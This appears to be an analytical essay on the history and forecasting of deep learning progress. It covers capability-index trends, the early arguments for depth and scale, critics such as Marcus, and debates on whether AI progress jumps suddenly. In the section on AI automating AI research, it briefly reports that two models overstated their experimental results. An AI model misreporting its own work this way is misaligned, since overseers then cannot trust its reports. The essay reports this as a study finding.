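No general measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) exists for 2006 to 2015. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines at least four scores for each model. It does not flatten out as an error rate does near zero, because harder benchmarks can still separate models when the easy ones are nearly solved. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

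The candidate for a break in the trend is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. There was also a small initial jump. In mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. After about seven months, the faster rate had added more points than the initial jump.

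Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more strictly than anyone has tested the break of 2010. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a single line, two lines, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this, adding one data point at a time. Two separate lines did best on three of four measures, which were METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so even here the data do not establish a sharp break.

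On the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, a single line fit the data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speedup focus heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can easily check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

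The date of the speed-up is also in doubt. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The individual scores partly support the earlier date. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points higher. Over the following year, the best score among models without reasoning rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one that was close to the later pace. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the flat year may be partly due to measurement error. If it was real, progress had already sped up before reasoning models appeared.

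This change also had a different cause from the one in 2010. Training compute for the largest language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a sudden increase in that growth is unlikely to explain why the pace doubled in 2024. The likelier causes, which Epoch lists, are more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and models that write out their reasoning. All three arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

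The newest models are ahead of even the faster trend, which Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026. In mid-August the record was still Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, two points below the trend line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026. The line predicts 168.0 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 therefore reached its score about five months earlier than the line predicts, but was still just inside the interval. Scores also change slightly when Epoch updates the index, and Gemini 3 Pro's changed by almost a point. One result at the edge of the expected range, after a summer below the line, is not enough to establish another change of slope.

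A higher index score does not guarantee an equal gain in useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

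## How far toward general intelligence could these methods go?

Deep learning has gone further toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, than most of its critics expected. Its early supporters hoped that depth, a single learning algorithm for every task, and scale would drive progress. Of the three, scale has the best record. The mathematical argument for depth was sound, but researchers could infer little from it about what networks can learn. Scientists still dispute the biological case for a single algorithm, though something like one has worked in practice. By late 2026, AI systems could prove famous conjectures but had trouble inventing a better training method. People still disagree about whether the field needs a new approach.

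### The argument from depth

In their 2007 chapter, Bengio and LeCun argued that shallow methods such as support vector machines were too inefficient to reach AI. One of their main examples was parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd number of ones.

Fifteen gates in four levels can compute the parity of 16 binary digits. Each gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which gives the parity of that pair. Eight gates handle the digits in pairs, four combine the eight results, two combine those, and the last one gives the answer.

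To compute whether a string of 16 binary digits has an odd number of 1s, a circuit with only two levels, in which AND gates feed a single OR gate, needs 32,768 AND gates. Flipping any digit changes the parity, so a gate that ignored one digit would accept both an odd string and the even string that differs from it only there. Each gate therefore has to check all 16 digits and accepts exactly one string. The circuit needs one gate for each odd string, and half of the 65,536 possible strings are odd.

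But the result depends on the kind of gate. A unit in a neural network can add up its inputs and switch on when the total reaches a threshold. In a network with one hidden layer of 16 such units, the first can switch on if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output unit then adds the first unit's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's, and so on. For a string with five 1s, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for a string with six it is 0. This shallow network needs about as many units as the deep circuit needs gates. Bengio and LeCun list a version of this solution, so parity does not show that a neural network has to be deep.

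The parity problem does count against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, a common similarity function that treats two inputs as alike only if they are close together. Such an SVM needs at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ stored examples to compute the parity of N digits. For 16 digits that is again 32,768, half of all possible inputs, so the SVM would be memorising answers.

A more practical example is detecting a 5-by-5-pixel pattern that can appear at, say, 1,000 places in a one-megapixel image. A machine that compares whole images needs a template for each place, which takes a billion operations. Detectors that each cover one small patch take 25,000. If a second pattern can appear independently of the first, there are a million combinations, so the templates take a trillion operations while the detectors take 50,000. The saving comes from processing small patches, as convolutional networks do, and has little to do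 with depth, since the detectors form a single layer.

The strongest theoretical support for depth came from Johan Håstad's work on circuits in the 1980s. He showed that for any number of levels k, some functions that a small circuit with k + 1 levels can compute would need exponentially many gates in a circuit with only k. LeCun (2008) described this as trading space for time, since a deep machine does more steps in sequence with less hardware. He thought visual recognition was one of the tasks that benefit from depth, which was a reasonable guess, but the theorems did not establish it.

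### Can a network learn parity?

Even if a small deep network can perform a task, training may never find the weights that do so. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested this on parity. They set a deep network's weights by hand to compute parity exactly, added random noise to the weights, and then trained the network. With a little noise, training recovered the solution. With more noise, it failed even after 100 million random strings. They then fixed which connections the network could use and trained only their strengths. This helped, but training still failed from typical random starts.

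Nye and Saxe got a similar result with another of Bengio and LeCun's examples, the fast Fourier transform. This procedure splits a sound or other signal into its frequencies in several stages, which takes far fewer multiplications than doing it in one stage. They gave a deep network the exact gradient, as if it had unlimited training data. The network still did not find the efficient solution unless it started close to that solution.

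*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) had already explained why parity is so hard to learn. Training works by small improvements, but a nearly correct solution to parity scores no better than a useless one. A network that handles 15 of the 16 digits correctly and ignores the last is right exactly half the time, the same as random guessing.

They made this precise for a version of the task in which only some of the d digits count and the network has to find out which. The gradient can guide training only if it differs depending on which digits count. They proved that it hardly differs at all:

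variance of the gradient ≤ G² ÷ 2ᵈ

Here G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 digits there are over a billion possible subsets, and in the experiments, networks trained on inputs of about that length did no better than guessing. The bound holds for any network, however deep. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) adds that gradient descent can learn parity from a specially built starting point, but not from a random one in any practical number of steps.

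So training could not find one of the functions that Bengio and LeCun had used to argue for depth. Nye and Saxe call this a puzzle, because deep networks work so well on real tasks. A likely explanation is that partial solutions do improve performance on real tasks. For example, an edge detector helps somewhat in recognising a cat, even before the network has learned anything about ears.

Training can supply partial credit artificially. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues showed a network several pictures of sloping lines and asked whether the number that sloped one way was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned slowly, and with enough pictures it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

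Language models now do something similar when they write out their reasoning in what researchers call a chain of thought. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the next digit, so each step is easy to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a single-layer transformer can learn a form of parity in one update if its training includes the correct intermediate answers. Without them, it needs a great many updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the positive result to parity over all the digits.

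This partly supports the idea of trading space for time, because writing out 15 intermediate answers means doing 15 steps in sequence. But the extra steps come from running the same network repeatedly, so practical results are better evidence for deep networks themselves. On Switchboard's telephone calls, for example, a network with seven hidden layers made far fewer errors than one with a single wide layer and about as many weights.

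### One algorithm for every task

LeCun (2009) asked in a talk what algorithm could train a network as deep as the visual system, which has about ten layers. He credited Hinton with the broader question of how the neocortex learns. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain and handles perception, language and planning. If all of it learns in the same way, researchers might need to discover only one algorithm. Andrew Ng (2013), then at Stanford and Google, called this the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis in his slides *Deep Learning* and described deep learning as "our best shot at progress towards real AI".

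Ng's evidence came from animals with surgically rewired brains. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the best-known case. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that the signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. In the adult ferrets, this area had patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets could tell a light from a sound using mainly the new pathway. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

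Makin and Krakauer doubt that the area had taken on a new function, because the ferrets only had to tell a light from a sound, a simple task that did not require the new map of angles. They argue that the cortex can't take on arbitrary functions at any age. The original researchers concluded only that the primary sensory areas perform certain similar operations on whatever signals they receive. That would support a shared method for the early stages of perception, but it would not show that a single algorithm also handles language and planning.

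*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, adds an argument from genetics. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each carrying two bits of information. If half of that difference concerns the brain, the brain's share is 125 million bits. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Genes therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, and the brain must get most of its detail from general rules of growth and from learning.

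But 125 million bits is still as much information as 25 million words of English, which leaves room for many separate mechanisms. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, believed that intelligence comes from a large number of very different processes, and pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures. According to the textbook, different structures could still arise from common principles, and the evidence does not settle the question.

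The "no free lunch" theorem also limits any such algorithm. No method can learn every possible task well, because any assumption that helps with some tasks hurts with others. Bengio and LeCun accepted this and aimed for the narrower set of tasks that people and animals can learn, which they called the AI-set. They hoped that a few broad assumptions would cover most of it. Convolutional networks, for instance, assume that neighbouring pixels are related, a simple assumption that holds for nearly all images.

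This narrower hope has done well in engineering, whatever the truth about the cortex. In their 2021 Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note that researchers had used the transformer to process language, locate objects in images and solve integrals. A transformer builds in fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network does, so it is closer to a general method. The objective of predicting missing content did not transfer so easily from language to video. A model can predict a missing word by choosing from a fixed list, but a video can continue in far too many ways to list, and in 2021 the three researchers considered that problem essentially unsolved.

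### Scale and the forecast of 2028

Hinton told Markoff in 2012 that deep learning scaled very well, and that making networks bigger and faster would keep improving them. The table compares the number of weights in several networks with the brain's 100 trillion connections.

| Network | Year | Weights | Brain connections per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network for MNIST | 2006 | 1.7 million | 59 million |
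| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.7 million |
| Google's network trained on YouTube images | 2012 | 1.15 billion | 87,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 67,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 |

A weight is only a rough counterpart of a connection between brain cells, so we can't use the last column to work out how large a network needs to be. It does show how much smaller the networks of 2006 were than the brain, which had inspired them. If size mattered as much as Hinton thought, people could learn little about the limits of the method from these networks' modest results.

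Some early evidence for scale also counted against depth. Ng's slides include a test of k-means on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. K-means sorts image patches into groups and describes each new patch by its distance from the centre of every group. It has one layer of features and almost no settings to adjust. With 1,600 features it classified 77.9 percent of the photographs correctly, and with 4,000 it reached 79.6 percent. A three-layer network built from restricted Boltzmann machines reached 71.0 percent. Ng concluded that the choice of algorithm mattered, but that methods able to handle many features had a big advantage.

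Deep networks later outperformed shallow methods on such tasks too, but the earlier result shows that researchers in those years could easily mistake the benefits of size for those of a particular training method.

Bengio and colleagues agreed in 2021 that larger systems generally work much better, and noted that GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2. But they thought scale alone could not fix several deficiencies. Networks needed far more examples than people do, and they performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training. They were best at tasks people do without effort, such as recognising an object, and much weaker at tasks that take a deliberate series of steps.

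Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, used the growth of computing power to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. In a blog post at the end of 2011, before AlexNet, he repeated an earlier forecast as a probability curve with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. He also expected an impressive early version within eight years, one that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. A single network could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound. If Gato counts as the early version, Legg's eight-year forecast was a little over two years too early.

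In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shane Legg still gave a date of about 2028 for AGI. The podcast Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast the interview as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. By AGI he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would test a machine on a wide range of tasks, then have people search for anything that most people can do and it cannot. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would accept that AGI had probably arrived.

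Legg did not expect scale alone to be enough for general intelligence. A language model learns slowly through its weights, over trillions of words, and very quickly from the text in front of it, but it has no way of learning between these two extremes. People do, because the hippocampus lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. Legg thought that giving models this ability would take a change in network design. He also thought that real creativity requires searching through possibilities, as AlphaGo did when it found a move that human players would hardly ever have chosen, and that the language models of 2023 mostly imitated human writing. Still, he saw no major obstacles, only more research to do.

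Reasoning models appeared the following year. They partly do what Legg described, since they can try several approaches to a problem before answering. The networks are still transformers trained by backpropagation, but they also needed reinforcement learning. Bengio and his co-authors were therefore right that bigger networks alone would not make deliberate reasoning reliable, although the solution was fairly close to existing methods.

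### Marcus on abstraction and data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, responded to Markoff's article within days in The New Yorker with *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He called deep learning important but only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He wrote that it had no obvious way to draw logical inferences or represent causes, and that it would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to".

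Marcus had studied the idea of "identical to" in the 1990s. Suppose a network has to copy a binary number, and every number in its training set is even, so the last digit is always 0. People who see a few such examples usually work out that the rule is to copy the number, and they copy odd numbers correctly too. The standard networks of the time put a 0 at the end of every number. Each output unit learned separately, so the last one, which had only been trained to produce 0, did not benefit from what the others had learned about copying their own digits.

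In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten limits, starting with the need for data. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you know at once whether you have one. Marcus argued that deep networks had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. He wanted researchers to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables, as algebra does.

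His point about definitions did not hold up for long. In 2020 GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly in a sentence when given its definition. His general complaint about data has held up better, because a language model is still trained on many times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and what it learns from a definition is lost when the conversation ends, unless it or its developers save a note.

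Marcus was partly right about symbolic methods as well. Current systems write and run computer programs, and they often submit their mathematical proofs to a program that checks every step. These are symbolic tools, and Marcus has argued since 2025 that their success supports his view. But the networks come up with the programs and proofs and decide when to use the tools. In 2012 and 2018, he doubted that networks could do this.

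### Past fashions and the lesson of Go

Other sceptics argued from the history of AI rather than from how networks operate. Some argued online in 2015 that AI had already seen many exciting methods and none had led to AGI, so deep learning probably wouldn't either. One commenter predicted that in ten years deep learning would be just another chapter in the standard AI textbook.

That was a sensible starting point for someone with no inside knowledge. People who disagreed replied that deep networks could use far more computing power than earlier methods, and that they had succeeded across vision, speech and language. Both points proved important. Ten years later, nearly all leading AI systems used deep learning, so the prediction about the textbook was wrong in spirit. Whether the prediction about AGI was wrong depends on the definition of AGI, and by most definitions it had not arrived in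 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was also doubtful at first. In blog posts from 2008, he criticised the idea that neural networks would become intelligent because they resembled the brain. He argued that copying a few features of the brain would not help unless one knew which features mattered.

He changed his emphasis in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. He was worried because human intelligence now looked less complicated than it might have been, and existing algorithms seemed to have found some of its foundations. He did not conclude that deep learning would itself lead all the way to AGI.

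Critics pointed out that people could have said the same when computers beat the best chess players. Chess programs relied on searching through moves. Many people had once considered search central to intelligence, but the programs' success did not spread to other tasks. Go was also an unusually favourable test, because both players see the whole board, the result is clear, and a program can generate as much practice data as it needs by playing against itself. The critics added that people can learn from a single example and adapt when conditions change, which the networks of 2016 could not do.

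Yudkowsky's inference has held up better than the comparison with chess suggested it would. The search methods used in chess had little to offer for translation or image recognition, but the kind of network in AlphaGo had already succeeded in several other fields, which was the better reason to take the result seriously. The critics were right about what networks lacked, though these gaps narrowed faster than they expected, at least for learning from an example in the model's input.

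### What lasted

Researchers have mostly abandoned layer-wise pretraining, restricted Boltzmann machines and sigmoid hidden layers, but some broader ideas lasted. In his slides, Ng names two, learning several layers of representation and learning features from unlabelled data, and stresses that a method must scale. All leading language models still use these ideas, along with gradient descent, which researchers have used since the 1980s.

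In a 2007 chapter, Bengio and LeCun described the kind of learner they wanted. It would have many layers and millions of adjustable weights. It would learn from very large datasets without going over them repeatedly, use unlabelled data, and discover concepts that help with many tasks. After training on enough different tasks, they hoped, it might learn a new one from only a few labelled examples. This description fits GPT-3 well, except that GPT-3 is at least a thousand times larger. GPT-3 came 13 years later, and its developers trained it by a method that the chapter does not mention. Bengio and LeCun's general predictions about what a successful system would look like have held up much better than the method they were excited about then.

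### The record by late 2026

Mathematics has provided the strongest evidence against the old doubts about reasoning. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In September OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

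These proofs require long chains of inference about abstract objects, which Marcus expected to be difficult for deep learning. But a computer can check the answers in this field, so the proofs are weaker evidence about work that has no such check.

The *Remote Labor Index*, a broader test introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is very fast progress, but the system still fell short on most projects.

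AI systems have done worse at improving their own methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. This is only one task, but it matters because systems that cannot invent new methods will depend on people to find anything important that deep learning still lacks.

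Forecasters have not settled on a date either. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

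Those dates are very far from Legg's 2028, but they are for a different milestone. Legg's requires AI to do what people can typically do, while the panel had to consider the best tenth of professionals in every such occupation, so one occupation where AI lagged would delay the date. The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes result and most of the year's gains on freelance work. Legg's date is about two years away. The remaining failures on ordinary paid work make his forecast far from certain, but it looks much more plausible than it did in 2011.

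Some of the people who built deep learning still think it needs a new approach. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company aiming to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, and plan. He has long argued that predicting text is not enough for this. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise much worse than people, and that progress would again depend more on research ideas than on scale.

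LeCun's proposed systems would still be deep networks trained by gradient descent, and the memory Legg considers missing would be added to such a network. For both, the disagreement is mainly about what a network should learn to predict and how it should store what it learns. Marcus wants a larger change, with explicit symbols and rules inside the system, not just in the tools it uses.

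## Does this episode make a future jump in AI more likely?

The rise of deep learning is only weak evidence that AI capability will jump suddenly in the future. It is stronger evidence that the rate of progress can change with at most a few years of warning, which only people following the right tests would get. Forecasters still disagree about how early anyone could have noticed deep networks, and about whether a field as large as AI is now could overlook a comparable advance.

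### A low base rate

Some of the most worrying scenarios for AI depend on a jump, because one company or country could gain a decisive advantage only if its system were suddenly far better than the next best one. To assess how likely such a jump was, AI Impacts started with technology in general. It had verified about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress, including those from nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It then considered eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

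One of those arguments is that intelligence may be a simple invention. If so, researchers might find it in one or two steps, each bringing a large gain. Deep learning might already be that invention, in which case the remaining work would mostly be on hardware and adjustments. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The history of deep networks supports this reply. Convolutional networks date from 1989 and the central idea of layer-wise pretraining from 1991, and neither produced a jump when it appeared.

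Another argument concerns AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself. Some people considered it a jump in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated this, but said it would consider more jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. It might raise its estimate by more than the single case justified, because the case would also be evidence that people who expect AI to jump have good reasons they haven't spelled out.

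The years from 2006 to 2012 come close to providing such a case. The 2007 record on MNIST without image geometry was about 11 years ahead of its trend, and researchers had worked on that task. But AI Impacts sets aside measures with extra details that nobody wants for their own sake. Its example is miles per dollar on one brand of scooter, which will change more abruptly than miles per dollar by any transport. The rule against using an image's layout is a similar detail, though it has a purpose in research. The overall MNIST record may have jumped between 2010 and 2012, but only by about 15 digits in ten thousand, on a test that many vision researchers no longer took seriously. ImageNet mattered far more to them, and its record jumped only three to six years ahead of trend.

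Even a clear case might not change the estimate much. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is a "jumpy" field, in which any given measure has a 20 percent chance of a large jump. The forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI is an ordinary field, in which that chance is 2 percent. The table applies Bayes' rule to three possible findings.

| Finding | Chance that AI is jumpy | Chance of a jump on the next measure |
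|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 3.8% |
| Ten measures, no jumps | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Ten measures, one jump | 15% | 4.7% |
| One measure, one jump | 53% | 11.5% |

A jump on one measure out of ten barely raises the forecast. The forecast triples if the forecaster looks at only one measure and finds a jump, but tripling it is a mistake if that measure is famous because it jumped. ImageNet is famous largely because it jumped, so a fair count also has to include the speech, detection and digit records. AI Impacts makes a similar point about AlphaZero, which would be weak evidence about AI in general if it were the only jump among many lines of progress.

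### A few large insights or many small ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world in AI. Hanson expected AI to improve through a great many innovations, most of them small and spread across many teams. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more.

Deep learning fits neither view neatly. Its most important ideas were few and general, as Yudkowsky expected, but they were old by 2012. AlexNet needed smaller improvements, faster chips and a large set of labelled images to make them work on photographs. The later systems also needed enormous budgets, which fits Hanson's picture of a large industry better than the idea of a small group with a secret.

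Yudkowsky has claimed a partial victory on a different point, which is how widely one design would work without specialists adapting it to each task. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that he had argued for lower bounds on what general designs could do. His reaction to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 made him think he had half forgotten that his bounds were only lower bounds, and he had underestimated general designs. This is evidence for general methods, but a general method can still improve gradually.

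### Kosoy and Christiano

The most useful argument about whether progress is gradual or sudden took place in 2021 between the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated that autumn how abruptly AI would transform the world, and Kosoy was not persuaded by Christiano's case.

She took Christiano's view to be that big jumps are possible when few people work in a field, while in a crowded field people find the easy gains quickly and progress is then smooth. She objected that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but quite a few were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. If a small group used some new "Technology X" to build a transformative AI, a defender of Christiano's view could always say afterwards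 that Technology X had been an uncrowded field.

Christiano replied that the boundary should depend on what people want. Many people pursue an obviously valuable goal in every way they can see, and progress towards such goals is mostly gradual on most measures. He accepted that an obscure method sometimes overtakes the best existing one on a task people care about, but thought this accounted for a small part of progress. An exception for AI would need a specific argument, like the one physicists could have given for nuclear weapons.

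He was not certain that the path would be smooth. He gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double within a single year before it had ever doubled within four, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of something as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined. He had thought that such a fourfold acceleration had no precedent. When another participant pointed to two possible cases around the beginnings of agriculture, he admitted his mistake, though he distrusted the figures for that period.

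Kosoy then proposed her own model, in which some progress comes from improving existing technology and some from qualitatively new ideas. Turning a new idea into a working product takes much detailed work, so the first version is usually only a little better than what people already have. A new idea therefore changes the rate of progress more than its level. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend until the next new idea arrives, but not past it. She added that the gap between an idea and a working version is shorter in software than elsewhere, which should make progress there less smooth.

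Christiano agreed with much of this. He mainly disagreed about the first version of a new technology, which he expected to be worse than the existing one and to need years of work to catch up. In a small field nobody may notice the new technology until it overtakes the old one, but in a big field people usually start investing serious money well before then. He gave solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning as examples. On this view both technologies improve continuously, and anyone who plots their progress can estimate when the two curves will cross.

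Kosoy replied that a technology also matures in stages, from theoretical idea to working demonstration, to record laboratory results, to commercial product. Deep learning had passed its rivals in the laboratory by 2021, but Christiano still considered it useless for nearly all practical tasks. A dangerous AI might not need to reach the commercial stage, so the crossover that matters for danger could come earlier than the one investors watch. She also thought Christiano's argument supported only short-term predictions. She did not expect a new technology within the next year, but would not have been very surprised by one within the next decade. Christiano thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years but unlikely to within five.

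Kosoy's and Christiano's models can produce the same record of best results. The record follows whichever method is ahead, so it bends when one smoothly improving method overtakes another. The bend Kosoy describes can therefore come from the two smooth curves Christiano describes. The practical question is whether anyone can see the second method improving before it overtakes the first.

### Who could have seen the crossover coming?

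For handwritten digits, the data were public. In 2003, the best ordinary networks without knowledge of image geometry had an error rate of 1.6 percent, down from 2.95 in 1998, an average fall of 0.27 percentage points a year. The SVM record was 1.4 percent and not moving. A straight line puts the crossing at

(1.6 − 1.4) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.7 years

or some time in 2004. Repeating the exercise with the 2005 figure of 1.51 percent puts it in about 2006, which is when it happened. Someone who trusted only the slower pace from 2003 to 2005 would have said 2007. All three forecasts are reasonably good, which counts in Christiano's favour.

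However, these networks had one or two hidden layers. No one could have drawn the same trend line for deeper networks without image-specific structure, because researchers seldom published their failures. Even someone who forecast that networks would soon misread slightly fewer digits than SVMs would have had little reason to expect what happened on ImageNet six years later.

For photographs, the evidence was more striking, but fewer people used it. By 2007, five years before AlexNet, LeCun had shown that a convolutional network made less than a fifth as many errors as an SVM on cluttered images of toys. But most vision researchers did not think such laboratory tests carried over to their own images, and nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. Christiano's model requires people to publish data and pay attention to it, and most people in computer vision did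 not pay attention to these results.

Speech recognition developed more as Christiano would expect. A pretrained network beat the best earlier method on the small TIMIT benchmark in 2009, and within three years Microsoft, Google and IBM had all built large systems of this kind. Companies invested after deep networks had beaten earlier methods in the laboratory but before deep networks had taken over the industry, so Kosoy's separate stages of maturity are useful here too.

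How much warning do two crossing curves give? Suppose the old method's errors fall at a steady proportional rate r₁ and the new method's at a faster rate r₂, and people start to take notice when the new method makes k times as many errors as the old. Then

warning time = ln k ÷ (r₂ − r₁)

With k = 1.5, the digits give 3.3 years of warning, since r₂ was about 0.12 a year between 1998 and 2003 and r₁ was zero. On ImageNet, r₁ was about 0.09 before AlexNet and r₂ about 0.40 afterwards. If networks had already been improving at that later rate before AlexNet, the same k would have given only 1.3 years of warning. A new method that improves faster therefore gives less warning, which makes the most important crossovers the hardest to foresee. There is no warning at all unless somebody runs the new method on the right test while it still performs worse than the old one.

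Kosoy's claim that trends cannot be extended across a new idea holds up well on ImageNet, where errors soon fell far below the old trend. It holds up less well on MNIST, where the overall record barely moved for three years after the 2006 methods arrived, and on telephone speech, where errors fell no faster after 2011 than in the good years from 2002 to 2004. Her account, in which the first version of a new idea is modest, fits the 2009 speech result. It fits AlexNet only if LeCun's 1989 convolutional network counts as the first version, which is a fair way to count but puts 23 years of work between the idea and its success.

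### Do surprises shrink as a field grows?

In 2006 only a few academic groups worked on deep learning, and three people built AlexNet using two graphics cards. Christiano argued that newcomers can still appear suddenly, but on a scale that keeps shrinking relative to the field. He thought the remaining surprises came mainly from private projects that involved perhaps 20 person-years of work before any public announcement, and that even these were becoming rarer.

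There is also an economic argument for this. AI Impacts imagines a gun that would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but the value a buyer gets for the money would not. The group admits that it doesn't know how well history supports the argument. The argument also works only if people expect the gain, and in 2006 few people outside the deep learning groups did, so nobody spent heavily in advance.

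Kosoy's complaint about boundaries also applies here. Although deep learning was a tiny field in 2006, computer vision was not, and leading university and company teams entered the ImageNet contest with their best conventional systems. Having many teams did not make progress more gradual, because they were all improving the same kind of method. Gradual progress seems to depend on how many people work on alternatives, and that number can stay low while the field grows.

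She also questioned the direction of cause and effect. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements will attract many people, so progress in crowded fields may be smooth because of the kind of problem they involve. Adding people to a field with a few large discoveries might only make those discoveries come sooner. Another participant thought that having more people must make progress smoother, since the successes and failures of many separate projects average out.

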